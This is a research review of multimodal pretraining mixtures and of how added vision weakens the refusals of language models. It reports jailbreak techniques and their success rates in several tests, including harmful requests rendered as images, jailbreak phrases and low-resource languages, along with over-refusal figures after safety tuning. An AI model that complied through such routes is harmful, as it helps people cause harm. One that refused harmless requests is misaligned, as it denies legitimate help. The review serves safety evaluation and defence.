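If the developer adds the images and keeps all the text, the model does as well on text as a text-only model trained with 1 / 0.899 = 1.11 times the computation, so the images help. If the total computation is fixed, text gets only 1 / 1.3 = 77% of it. The model then does only as well on text as a text-only model trained with 0.77 / 0.899 = 86% of the computation, so adding images makes it worse at text. Both results come from the same data and fitted curve.

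To match the text-only model's loss, the developer would need 1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169 times the original budget, or about 17% more. With 0.1 multimodal tokens per text token, the developer would need about 5% more. These figures assume the developer picks the best model size for each budget and that all the mixtures share the same loss floor and rate of improvement. They are estimates from a fitted model, and nobody has trained a pair of models to check them directly.

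*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* directly tests the effect of replacing text tokens with visual tokens. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens in total, and the team varied how many were text. They split the visual tokens evenly between describing images and generating them.

| Text share | Text perplexity | Language accuracy | Visual question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.27 | 41.89 | 32.7 |
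| 20% | 17.51 | 44.46 | 36.1 |
| 30% | 16.73 | 45.03 | 35.0 |
| 40% | 16.31 | 45.79 | 36.8 |
| 50% | 15.98 | 46.59 | 37.0 |

Replacing text with image data raises perplexity more when little text is left. Cutting the text share from 20% to 10% raised perplexity by 1.76, while cutting it from 50% to 40% raised it by only 0.33. Past a certain point, extra image data made the models worse at vision as well as language. The model with a 10% text share answered visual questions worst (last column), even though it saw 900 billion visual tokens and the best model, with a 50% share, saw 500 billion.

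### What text does for vision

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also tested how much text data improves visual understanding. The experiment fixed the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion text tokens, raising the language share from 0% to 80%. Accuracy on visual questions rose with each increase in text in all four benchmark groups. The largest relative gains were on questions that need outside knowledge and on reading charts or text in images.

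Longer training and better understanding of the questions might each explain some of the gain, but neither seems sufficient. The model with an 80% language share trained on five times as many tokens as the one with no text, but a higher text share still helped vision in the replacement test, which held total training constant. In the fixed-vision experiment, text also improved image generation without a prompt, which involves no questions.

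Tong and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied data. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions plus 80 billion tokens of other data beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions alone. This held whether the other data was text, captioned images or video. They also trained models on combinations of text and multimodal data, using 0 to 100 billion tokens of each. More text consistently improved image generation, while more visual data hardly affected language performance.

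Image data helps language much less than text helps image learning. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* fixed the text at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens of captioned images. Language scores dropped slightly and perplexity got marginally worse, which the paper attributes mainly to the difference between captions and ordinary text. The small gains in Wu and colleagues' runs came from mixtures that were at most 23% multimodal and included interleaved documents, so the two results can both be right. The effect of image data on language probably depends on how much caption-like text comes with it.

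### Choosing a mixture

Brown and colleagues compared several mixtures and chose 70% text sequences and 30% image-text sequences, which gave the best visual understanding while only slightly reducing text performance. Because images fill most of each image-text sequence, the mixture is about 70% ordinary text, 24% image tokens and 6% caption text. A "30% image" mixture can therefore mean different things in different papers, depending on whether captions count as image data.

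The same team also tested the usual commercial situation, in which a developer already has a text model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion text tokens, then continued training on a mixture that was 70% text. This second stage used as much computation as training on another 330 billion text tokens. Every multimodal design stayed within a point of a text-only control on average language accuracy. Replacing nearly a third of the text in the final stage therefore had very little effect on language accuracy, at least for a small model and on these benchmarks.

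Architecture made little difference to text scores but affected vision scores. Brown and colleagues found that models without an image encoder answered visual questions less well than models with one, even when the encoder started from random weights. This contradicts Shukor and colleagues, who reported that the two designs performed almost equally. Brown's team attributes that result to a learning rate that may have been too low for the encoder, and to a measure that hid the difference by averaging caption loss with text losses.

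Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, tried to turn such choices into a formula. They ran 268 experiments with models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, on mixtures of text, images and audio. For text and images, with no repeated data, the fitted formula is:

effective text tokens = text tokens × exp(−0.558 × image share)

If a developer trains on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the image share is 100 / 1,100 = 0.091, so the multiplier is exp(−0.051) = 0.95. The images cancel the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens, even though the developer removed no text. If the budget was fixed at 1.1 trillion tokens, the images also displaced 100 billion text tokens, for a total shortfall of about 150 billion.

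The effect on loss is smaller than it might appear from these numbers. In the full formula, one term of the text loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.34, so losing 5% of the effective data raises that term by less than 2%. A similar term for capacity rises as if the images had also removed about 4% of the model's parameters.

Under the formula, a second pass through the same image data is worth 63% of a pass through new data, a third pass 23%, and a fifth 3%. In the experiments, training on 5 billion image tokens five times did no better than training on 15 billion different ones once.

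For example, Khandelwal and colleagues used the fit to plan a 120-billion-parameter model with a budget of 15 trillion tokens, giving text, images and audio equal weight. The resulting plan had 9.7 trillion tokens of text (about 65% of the budget) and 2.6 passes through 1 trillion image tokens. The team warns against treating the coefficients as universal, because they depend on the data, the architecture and how images are converted to tokens. A developer who gave text more weight than audio would also get a different mix from the same formula.

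They found a more practical limit in one check, where they continued training a text-only model on 10 billion tokens of text, 20 billion of images and 20 billion of audio. The model's text loss rose sharply and did not settle, which the formula failed to predict. The prediction held when text made up 40 of the 50 billion tokens. A text share of 20% was evidently too low to protect what the model had already learned. Liew and colleagues saw a more severe version of this collapse when they continued training on captions alone.

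The content of the visual data matters as well as its amount. *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) collected 160 datasets of captions, interleaved documents, plain text and instructions, and tested ways of combining them in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the mixture helped more than filtering out poor examples. Models trained on mixtures with many instructions improved faster with scale than those trained on mixtures with many captions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens with the best recipe scored 63.6% across 33 tasks, 5.4 points higher than with FineVision, the strongest earlier open dataset.

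Brown and colleagues chose a mix with around 70% text, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* recommends 70% text, 25% image description and 5% image generation. Both come from Meta and use similar benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The Kimi Team's best schedule used only 10% image data, but those runs compared timing rather than amounts, so they did not test whether 10% was better than 30%.

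### Why the verdicts on text differ

The sharpest disagreement is between Wu and colleagues, whose models did slightly better on text benchmarks after training on more image data, and Khandelwal and colleagues, whose formula implies that images interfere with text even when the amount of text stays the same. Part of the difference may come from the measures. Khandelwal's team measured only loss, and a small rise in loss on web pages can accompany better scores on reasoning tests.

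Their models had to predict image tokens as well as text, which is a harder use of the same capacity. The influence of text on vision depended heavily on the image task. When the team fitted image description separately, text helped it, with a coefficient of +0.400, while the coefficient for image generation was −0.716. They could not separate the influence of images on text in the same way, because the image data combined both tasks. It is reasonable to expect less interference in a model that only reads images, and the results from Wu's team suggest this, but no run isolates the effect.

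Image generation alone can't explain the harm to text ability, since Tong and colleagues also trained models to generate images and found little harm. Their models had separate feed-forward layers for text and image tokens, while the models of Khandelwal and colleagues routed all tokens among the same experts, which did not specialize in text or images. For a model that takes images as input but doesn't generate them, and is trained mostly on text with some interleaved documents, adding image data probably has only a small effect on general language ability, positive or negative. The evidence for a substantial loss comes from mixtures with very little text.

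### Safety behaviour in these runs

None of the five controlled pretraining studies measured safety, and none gave the models harmful requests or counted refusals. Tong and colleagues tested perplexity, visual question answering and image generation. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* added language benchmarks to these. Wu and colleagues used 16 text benchmarks and 23 multimodal ones, Brown and colleagues used 12 text and 16 multimodal benchmarks, and Khandelwal and colleagues recorded only loss.

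Comparing these pretraining runs with text-only training gives little basis for predicting how a given mixture will affect refusals later. A stable benchmark average offers weak reassurance, because individual abilities can rise and fall without changing it, and the average does not include refusal.

The models trained by Wu and colleagues could be used to test whether image data in pretraining changes how well a model learns to refuse. They were trained on the same 250 billion text tokens but different amounts of multimodal data. Researchers could give each model the same instruction tuning and safety training, then compare responses to the same harmful and harmless typed requests. This experiment would not show what happens when a developer adds image training to a model that has already learned to refuse, which is how many of the models in published safety tests were made.

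## What adding vision does to the safety training of a text model

Many open multimodal models started as chat models that already refused harmful requests. Adding vision can weaken those refusals in two ways. Further training on captions and questions about pictures changes the chat model's weights, so it may start answering typed requests it used to refuse, even with no image attached. The modality gap, the difference between how the model represents images and text, may also keep the refusals from applying when an image is attached.

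Testing with text-only requests measures only the first harm. Some published figures come from comparing the original backbone on text-only requests with the finished model on requests that include images, so they combine the two harms.

### Typed requests before and after visual training

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text prompts to three language models and to the multimodal models built on them. The prompts came from AdvBench, which contains plainly harmful requests, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound risky, such as a question about killing a Python process. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance.

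| Model | AdvBench requests answered (%) | XSTest unsafe prompts answered (%) | XSTest safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (backbone) | 3.3 | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.5 | 26.5 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B Clean | 5.8 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B Mixed | 0.2 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Vicuna 13B (backbone) | 0.4 | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.1 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B Clean | 1.7 | 6.5 | 16.8 |
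| LLaVA-1.5 13B Mixed | 0.0 | 0.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B (backbone) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 31.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 11.2 |

After ordinary visual training, all three models answered more harmful requests than their backbones, but they also refused fewer harmless ones. The signal detection measure introduced earlier converts each refusal rate to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference, so a higher value means that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts better. On XSTest, it is 1.95 for Vicuna 7B and 1.98 for LLaVA 7B, and 2.28 for Vicuna 13B and 2.33 for LLaVA 13B. These two LLaVA models had become more likely to answer both kinds of prompt, but they still distinguished them as well as before.

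That does not hold for the versions of LLaVA that Zong and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by adjusting small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. For those models the measure fell to 1.67 and 2.14, so they lost some discernment as well as caution.

To find a cause, the team then checked LLaVA's training data with Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 247 examples, and the team retrained without them to produce the Clean checkpoints. At 7B, this recovered only a small part of the lost refusals. At 13B, the Clean model came within two prompts of its backbone, Vicuna 13B, on XSTest's unsafe set. But when the team added a known jailbreak phrase to the AdvBench requests, the Clean model complied with 63.5% of them, compared with 49.8% for Vicuna. Harmful training examples therefore explain some of the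 loss in safety, but probably not most of it.

For the Mixed checkpoints, the team added its own safety dataset, VLGuard, to the visual training. VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 question-answer pairs, and some of the answers are refusals. It made up about 0.3% of the data in LLaVA's second training stage. The 7B Mixed model refused more unsafe and fewer safe XSTest prompts than Vicuna did, which raised the signal detection measure to 2.68. On FigStep, a benchmark that presents harmful requests as rendered text, the attack success rate fell from 90.4% to zero. FigStep is better evidence that the refusals generalise than VLGuard's test set, whose images come from the same collections as the training images.

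Training on a text-only safety dataset also reduced compliance to zero on AdvBench but left it at 87.0% on FigStep. On some other benchmarks, text-only safety training scores as well as multimodal training.

### Later evidence on changed weights

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the data more thoroughly and found a larger loss of safety. They removed every example whose text or image was flagged by Llama Guard 3 or an explicit-image detector, respectively, then gave Llama 2 Chat 7B LLaVA's visual training. The attack success rate on typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Disguised requests from WildJailbreak account for much of this increase. On SorryBench, the other typed test, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

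Here too, the model became less cautious, with refusals of XSTest's harmless questions falling from 68.0% to 19.6%. The direction is clear, but the starting level is uncertain. Zong and colleagues had measured 31.6% for the same backbone on the same benchmark, presumably because they used a different prompt set-up or list of refusal phrases.

Experiments that freeze some of a model's layers during training connect the loss of safety training to changes in the weights. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusal, the model kept more of its safety training, though the improvement was mostly on typed requests. Freezing other layers did not give the same protection.

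The team also tried mixing VLGuard into the visual training as a remedy. This cut the attack success rate on requests with images from 96.2% to 3.1%, but text-only requests still succeeded 44.8% of the time. These results are much less reassuring than those for the Mixed checkpoints, probably because the prompts were harder and the backbone was different.

Training on VLGuard after the visual training reduced both rates to 0.7%. The resulting model refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, and its score on the visual benchmark MME fell from 61.2 to 2.0, though its scores on two other visual benchmarks fell by only 3 to 5 points. Zong and colleagues had earlier found similar over-refusal in LLaVA, which refused 58.4% of harmless XSTest questions when they tuned it on VLGuard alone, but only 19.2% when they added 5,000 ordinary examples. Some of the over-refusal therefore comes from giving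 the model too few harmless requests to answer.

Lee and colleagues got a better balance by averaging the weights of the over-cautious model and one tuned on visual chat, in a ratio of four to six. The merged model kept most of the safety of the first and most of the visual ability of the second.

Safety tuning can still make newer models refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate for harmless requests on MOSSBench from 21.0% to 95.0%. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* reports that existing methods either fail on hard cases or upset the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

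These results don't show that the images themselves weaken refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusals in a text-only model, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Visual instruction tuning consists almost entirely of requests that the model should answer, and training on these may be enough to make it less likely to refuse others. Training the same backbone on the same instructions without the images would show how much the images contribute.

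### Measuring the distance between image and text

The second possible harm can occur without any change to the backbone. The first stage of LLaVA's recipe trains only the projection, so if an attached image weakens refusals at that point, the cause must be the vectors that the projection produces.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested whether the distance between image vectors and text vectors predicts unsafe answers. They used an existing measure, the modality integration rate (MIR):

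MIR = log of the sum, over all layers, of the Fréchet distance between image vectors and text vectors

At each layer, the calculation first rescales the vectors so that text vectors have an average length of 1, and drops outliers. The Fréchet distance then compares the centres and spreads of the image and text vectors. In one dimension, it is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If image values averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and text values averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be 4 + 1 = 5. A higher MIR means a wider gap between image and text vectors.

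The team measured safety with 750 harmful typed requests from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a related photograph from the web. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a judge model labelled harmful. Across a handful of models from the LLaVA, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4 families, the unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR measured after fine-tuning, and 0.78 with MIR measured after the first stage, which trained only the projection.

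These correlations are based on very few models. A correlation must exceed about 0.88 with five independent models, or about 0.81 with six, to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Some of these models also share a backbone and a first training stage, so they are not independent.

MIR after the first stage also had a correlation of 0.93 with MIR after fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the gap emerges in pretraining and persists. The gap clearly exists by the end of the first stage, but that stage may simply have failed to close it, since an untrained projection would presumably also place image vectors far from text. The second stage can also change the gap. From the same 7B starting point, with an MIR of 3.35, full fine-tuning lowered MIR to 3.09 and LoRA raised it to 3.81.

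### Narrowing the gap with REGAP

The team's method, REGAP, adds a penalty to the first stage of training. For each image and its caption, it takes the squared distance between every image vector and every text vector at the input to the backbone, and averages them:

total loss = caption loss + α × average squared distance

During a short warm-up, the software sets α so that the two terms are about the same size, then keeps it fixed. The penalty alone would pull every image vector towards the average text vector and erase the information in the picture, so the caption loss is needed to preserve it. REGAP needs no safety data and adds about 5% to training time. In the original LLaVA, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. REGAP greatly reduced that distance, and the reduction persisted after fine-tuning.

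The table gives unsafe rates in percent for a LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 7B. The first column is Vicuna 7B on typed requests alone.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with REGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| HADES, images optimised as attacks | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, related picture | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
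| MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and rendered text | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

On average, REGAP removed 5.6 of the 38 points that separate LLaVA from Vicuna, or about 15%. It was unlikely to remove them all, because LLaVA's second training stage had also changed the backbone's weights, and closing the gap at the input does not undo that. The other two models improved more: ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and MiniGPT-4's rate fell from 54.4% to 30.1% on HADES, the only benchmark on which it gave usable answers.

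REGAP also worked well with vision encoders trained to resist manipulated images. The best combination lowered LLaVA's average by more than the sum of the two methods' separate effects, but the resulting 33.5% was still far above Vicuna's 12.4%.

REGAP reduced LLaVA's visual ability slightly. LLaVA scored lower with REGAP on eight of ten benchmarks, mostly by about a point, and higher on two. The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on questions about text in images. The ten scores average 47.1 without REGAP and 46.5 with it, although the paper prints averages of 49.6 and 48.5. Yang and colleagues did not test the model on harmless requests that sound risky, so part of the safety gain could come from a general increase in caution.

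### Does the gap cause unsafe answers?

REGAP is stronger evidence than the correlation because the team changed the gap deliberately and unsafe answers became rarer in three models. The reduction was also smaller when the team applied the penalty to fewer image vectors.

Yet a model with a wider gap can be safer than one with a narrower gap. LLaVA with REGAP, which appears to be the row labelled "US" in the paper's table of MIR values, has a gap of 1.85 after fine-tuning and an average unsafe rate of 44.8%. ShareGPT4V without REGAP has a wider gap, 2.53, but a lower average unsafe rate, 39.5%. Other differences between the models, such as the quality of their training captions, evidently matter too.

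REGAP's effect on each test differed between models. In LLaVA, it helped most on HADES, where a picture accompanies a harmful typed request, and did almost nothing on FigStep, where the picture contains the request. But with REGAP, ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate on FigStep fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. A narrower gap might stop an image from disturbing how a model processes a typed request, without teaching the model to refuse a request it reads from an image. That would explain LLaVA's results but not ShareGPT4V's improvement on FigStep.

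A useful control would be a penalty that changed the projection just as much but left the gap as wide. Without that control, the gap is only a plausible partial cause in this family of models. The result may not apply to the encoder-free and jointly trained models described earlier, because they have no separate stage that trains only a projection.

### Unlearning in one modality and testing in the other

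If refusals depended only on where vectors lie, safety training on text would do little for images in a model with a wide gap. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, using unlearning, a form of training that makes specified harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while penalising changes in ordinary answers. In the main experiments, they trained LoRA add-ons only in the language model.

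Unlearning on harmful text reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks to below 5% in all three models tested. In LLaVA, the rate fell from 86% to 1%, although the model's internal representations of harmful images hardly changed (their similarity to the originals was 0.95, where 1 means identical). A model can thus learn to refuse harmful images without much change in how it represents them.

Results varied widely across the three after training on harmful images and testing with 72 typed requests. The table shows the share of typed requests answered without a refusal phrase and the share of answers that Llama Guard 4 classified as harmful, before and after unlearning.

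| Model | How the image reaches the backbone | No refusal phrase (%) | Judged harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | A network compresses it into 32 vectors | 95.2 → 3.1 | 15.3 → 2.8 |
| IDEFICS | Extra attention layers throughout the backbone | 100.0 → 31.9 | 31.9 → 9.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | A two-layer projection adds vectors to the text | 73.6 → 40.3 | 36.1 → 13.9 |

All three models ended below 1% by the refusal-phrase count on harmful requests with images, the kind used for unlearning, so unlearning had worked on these requests. The two columns disagree because broken or repetitive answers contain neither a refusal nor harm, so only the refusal-phrase count treats them as unsafe. But Llama Guard also failed to flag 74% of the post-unlearning answers that human reviewers considered unsafe, so the true rates probably lie between the columns.

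Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. InstructBLIP passes every image through a narrow bottleneck, which ties images closely to language, while LLaVA's looser connection lets the backbone handle the two separately. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested only one model of each design, and the three also differ in vision encoder and training data. InstructBLIP's developers had kept its backbone frozen, which could matter as much as the bottleneck. IDEFICS's accuracy on visual questions also fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, so some of its apparent safety may reflect general damage to the model.

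Even the transfer of safety training from text to images was fragile, which good results on FigStep alone would not have shown. The team showed the text-trained models 90 new pictures of harmful requests in varied styles. Between 58% and 69% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, and Llama Guard judged 16% to 39% of them harmful.

### Training on threatening pictures

Visual training with LLaVA's recipe made models less cautious, but training on a different choice of pictures made them more cautious. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, trained models on 700 generated images of ominous scenes, such as dark laboratories with surveillance screens and warning signs. A language model wrote 4,200 neutral questions and answers about the images, such as "What does this image show?" The training data contained no refusals or safety labels.

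The average attack success rate over three image benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 14.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.7% to 23.8% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, with similar reductions in two other models. VLGuard tuning gave almost the same averages. The models trained on threatening images refused only 2% to 3% of ordinary visual questions, while the VLGuard versions refused 9% to 13%. (VLGuard's 95% on MOSSBench came from requests designed to look risky, and from a different edition of Qwen3-VL.)

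The team's explanation is that exposure to threatening scenes makes a model more vigilant. In Qwen2.5-VL, they found that a feature associated with words such as "warning" and "refuse" became more active after training. Strengthening this feature in the original model lowered the attack success rate by 18 points, and removing it from the trained model raised the rate by 14.

The feature helps explain how the trained model refuses, but it does not show that the pictures caused the improvement. The team did not train a comparison model on ordinary pictures with the same kinds of questions. Such a model might also have improved, because practice at describing images could lead it to describe a harmful instruction on FigStep instead of following it. That explanation works less well for SPA-VL, where the danger lies in how the question relates to the picture. Qwen3-VL's rate still fell by half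 there.

Two further experiments bear on the role of image content. Training on 50 images in any one of 12 visual styles, from photorealistic to abstract, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's FigStep rate from 35.6% to between 11.2% and 13.7%. Style therefore hardly matters, but the results would look the same if describing pictures of any kind lowered the rate. In the other experiment, four language models each wrote the image prompts and answers for a set of 60 pictures, and the rates ranged from 12.0% to 28.8%. The set with the most plainly and consistently threatening imagery produced the lowest rate. This suggests that image content shapes safety behaviour, but the answers also differed between sets. A control with ordinary pictures could settle much of the doubt.

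### Early and late fusion

No published study appears to have compared the safety of early and late fusion under controlled conditions. The experiments described earlier, by Liew and colleagues and by Shukor and colleagues, measured ability rather than safety. Balaji and colleagues left early fusion to future work. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that integrate image and text to different degrees, but they counted wrong answers under attack rather than refusals. They call the trends correlational because the models also differ in family, size and data.

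*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes a shift towards early fusion, which makes the gap in the evidence more important. Early fusion could help in two ways. A model that has processed images throughout pretraining can learn to refuse afterwards, so later visual training need not erode those refusals. Its image and text representations have also had longer to develop together. But a late-fusion developer can also put safety training last, which would remove the first advantage. An early-fusion model could even be more dangerous if its safety training covered only typed requests, because it could understand harmful instructions in pictures that a model with weaker vision would misread.

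## Harmful requests in words and in pictures: comparative tests

A model that refuses a harmful request in typed words may not refuse it when part of the request is in a picture. Researchers test this by changing only the input to the same model, but they create the typed and picture versions in different ways. Some have people write both versions of each request. In the main test of this kind, the typed versions led to slightly more harmful answers. Other researchers convert a typed request, usually by showing its words as an image. In most of these tests, the picture versions led to more harmful answers.

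### 363 requests, each written twice

For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 red teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave) write 363 scenarios about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario has a text-only prompt and a prompt with an image, for a total of 726 prompts. Both versions use the same strategy, such as role play or telling the model not to refuse. Of the prompts with images, 211 combine harmful text with a harmless image, 89 put text inside the image, and 63 combine a harmful image with harmless text.

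The team sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus and Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral. Seventeen annotators rated the 2,904 answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written an answer or whether the prompt included an image. The attack success rate is the share of the 47,408 ratings that were above 1, so it includes answers that a rater found only mildly harmful. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues later published the rates for each kind of prompt in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026).

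| Model | Typed prompts (%) | Prompts with images (%) | All prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 30.1 | 8.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9 | 45.4 | 38.6 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
| Average | 35.0 | 30.3 | 32.7 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the presence of an image. Pixtral's rate was nearly six times Claude's, while the average rate for typed prompts was less than 5 percentage points higher than for prompts with images. That difference depends on GPT-4o, since the other three models average 36.6% on typed prompts and 37.9% on prompts with images.

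GPT-4o did well on prompts with images mainly by refusing them. Raters flagged outright refusals separately, and a statistical model fitted to their ratings estimated that GPT-4o refused 83% of prompts with images and 40% of those without. The prompt set contains no harmless requests, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o recognised the danger or tended to refuse prompts with images regardless of content.

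### The same prompts on newer models

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the team gave the same 726 prompts to the four models' successors. Twelve people rated the answers in English. For a comparison with Spanish, Ford and colleagues kept nine of the 12 raters, chosen to match a Mexican panel on demographics. The table gives attack success rates in percent for both panels.

| Model | Typed, 12 raters | With images, 12 raters | Typed, 9 raters | With images, 9 raters |
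|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 19 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 27 | 17.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen Omni | 33 | 35 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| Pixtral Large | 60 | 50 | 55.4 | 45.5 |

By either panel's ratings, the effect of images changed between model generations. GPT-4o's gap of 22 points shrank to about 1 in GPT-5, and most of Qwen's gap in the other direction disappeared. Pixtral, which had almost no gap between the two kinds of prompt, became 10 points more vulnerable to typed prompts. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's weakness or resistance to images will carry over to the next release.

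The overall change in the models' safety depends on which raters are counted. With all 12, the share of answers rated harmful rose from 19% to 27% for the GPT models and from 11% to 19% for Claude, but with only nine, both rates hardly changed. These figures imply that the three omitted raters found harm in about 43% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, compared with 11% for the other nine.

Ford and colleagues report that success rates fell in three of the four model families, but they compare the old models' English results with the new models' combined English and Spanish results. In English alone, Pixtral's rate fell from 62.4% to 50.5%, not to the reported 41.2%, and the GPT models' rate fell by only about one percentage point.

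The apparent deterioration of the GPT models also looks different when the ratings are separated by severity. With 12 raters, "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% of the total for GPT-4o to 14% for GPT-5, while "very" and "extremely harmful" ratings together fell from 9% to 5%. GPT-4o flatly refused in 63% of ratings and GPT-5 in 0.4%. GPT-5 usually wrote a substantive answer that raters considered harmless, but a strict rater can find more to object to in such an answer than in a one-line refusal.

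### English and Mexican Spanish

Ford and colleagues had native speakers translate all 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish. Nine raters per language then judged the answers in their own language, for a total of 52,272 ratings. Across both languages, the attack success rate was 26.0% for typed prompts and 24.4% for prompts with images.

The models ranked differently in English and Spanish. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable in English, at 50.5%, but its rate fell to 32.0% in Spanish. Qwen Omni's rate rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making it the most vulnerable model in Spanish. GPT-5's rate fell from 18.1% to 11.2%, and Claude's stayed at about 11%.

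In Spanish, the difference between typed prompts and prompts with images was 1.5 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Typed prompts were more effective against three of the four models, while prompts with images were more effective against GPT-5. The team treats all four differences as credible, but 1.5 points is only about five answers out of 363. The statistical model accounts for differences between scenarios and between raters, but not for the fact that nine people rated the same answer, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

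The team's main conclusion is that safety training fails in separate ways for language and for vision. Role play and other verbal strategies succeeded less often in Spanish than in English, while prompts with a harmful image and harmless text succeeded more often, with an odds ratio of 1.58. At that ratio, a success rate of 20% in English would become 28% in Spanish. A difference in the panel's overall strictness could not alone explain changes in opposite directions.

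Even so, Mexican and American raters may differ specifically in how they judge answers about pictures, and only 63 scenarios are of this kind. The evidence that rankings change with language is stronger than the evidence for two separate mechanisms.

The wording and content of a scenario mattered more than language or images. In the team's analysis, a scenario one standard deviation more effective than average had 5.7 times the odds of success. Choosing different scenarios could easily change the results by more than a one- or two-point difference between typed prompts and prompts with images.

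### Showing the same words as an image

Converting a typed request into an image keeps the wording the same in both formats. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) took harmful requests from AttaQ, an English collection, and machine-translated them into six other languages. They gave three models each request either as typed text or as a plain image of the same words, with no other instruction. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the average attack success rate over three samples of 140 requests, first for typed text and then for images.

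| Language | GPT-4.1-mini (%) | Llama 4 Scout (%) | Qwen2-VL 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |
| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |

In English, presenting harmful requests as images instead of typed text had little effect on two models and made the third safer. The large increases in unsafe responses came mostly in Czech, Slovenian and Valencian, for which models have less training data. GPT-4.1-mini refused 83% of the Valencian requests when they were typed but only 51% when they were shown as images.

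Poor translation can't easily explain these increases, because both versions use the same translation. A failure to read the image can't easily explain them either, because a model that couldn't read a request would rarely give a harmful answer to it. The models probably learned to refuse mainly from English text, and they seem to refuse more reliably when only the language or only the format changes than when both change. The pattern has exceptions, such as GPT-4.1-mini's rise in German, and all seven languages use the Latin alphabet. Lingua-SafetyBench, a later benchmark, covers ten languages.

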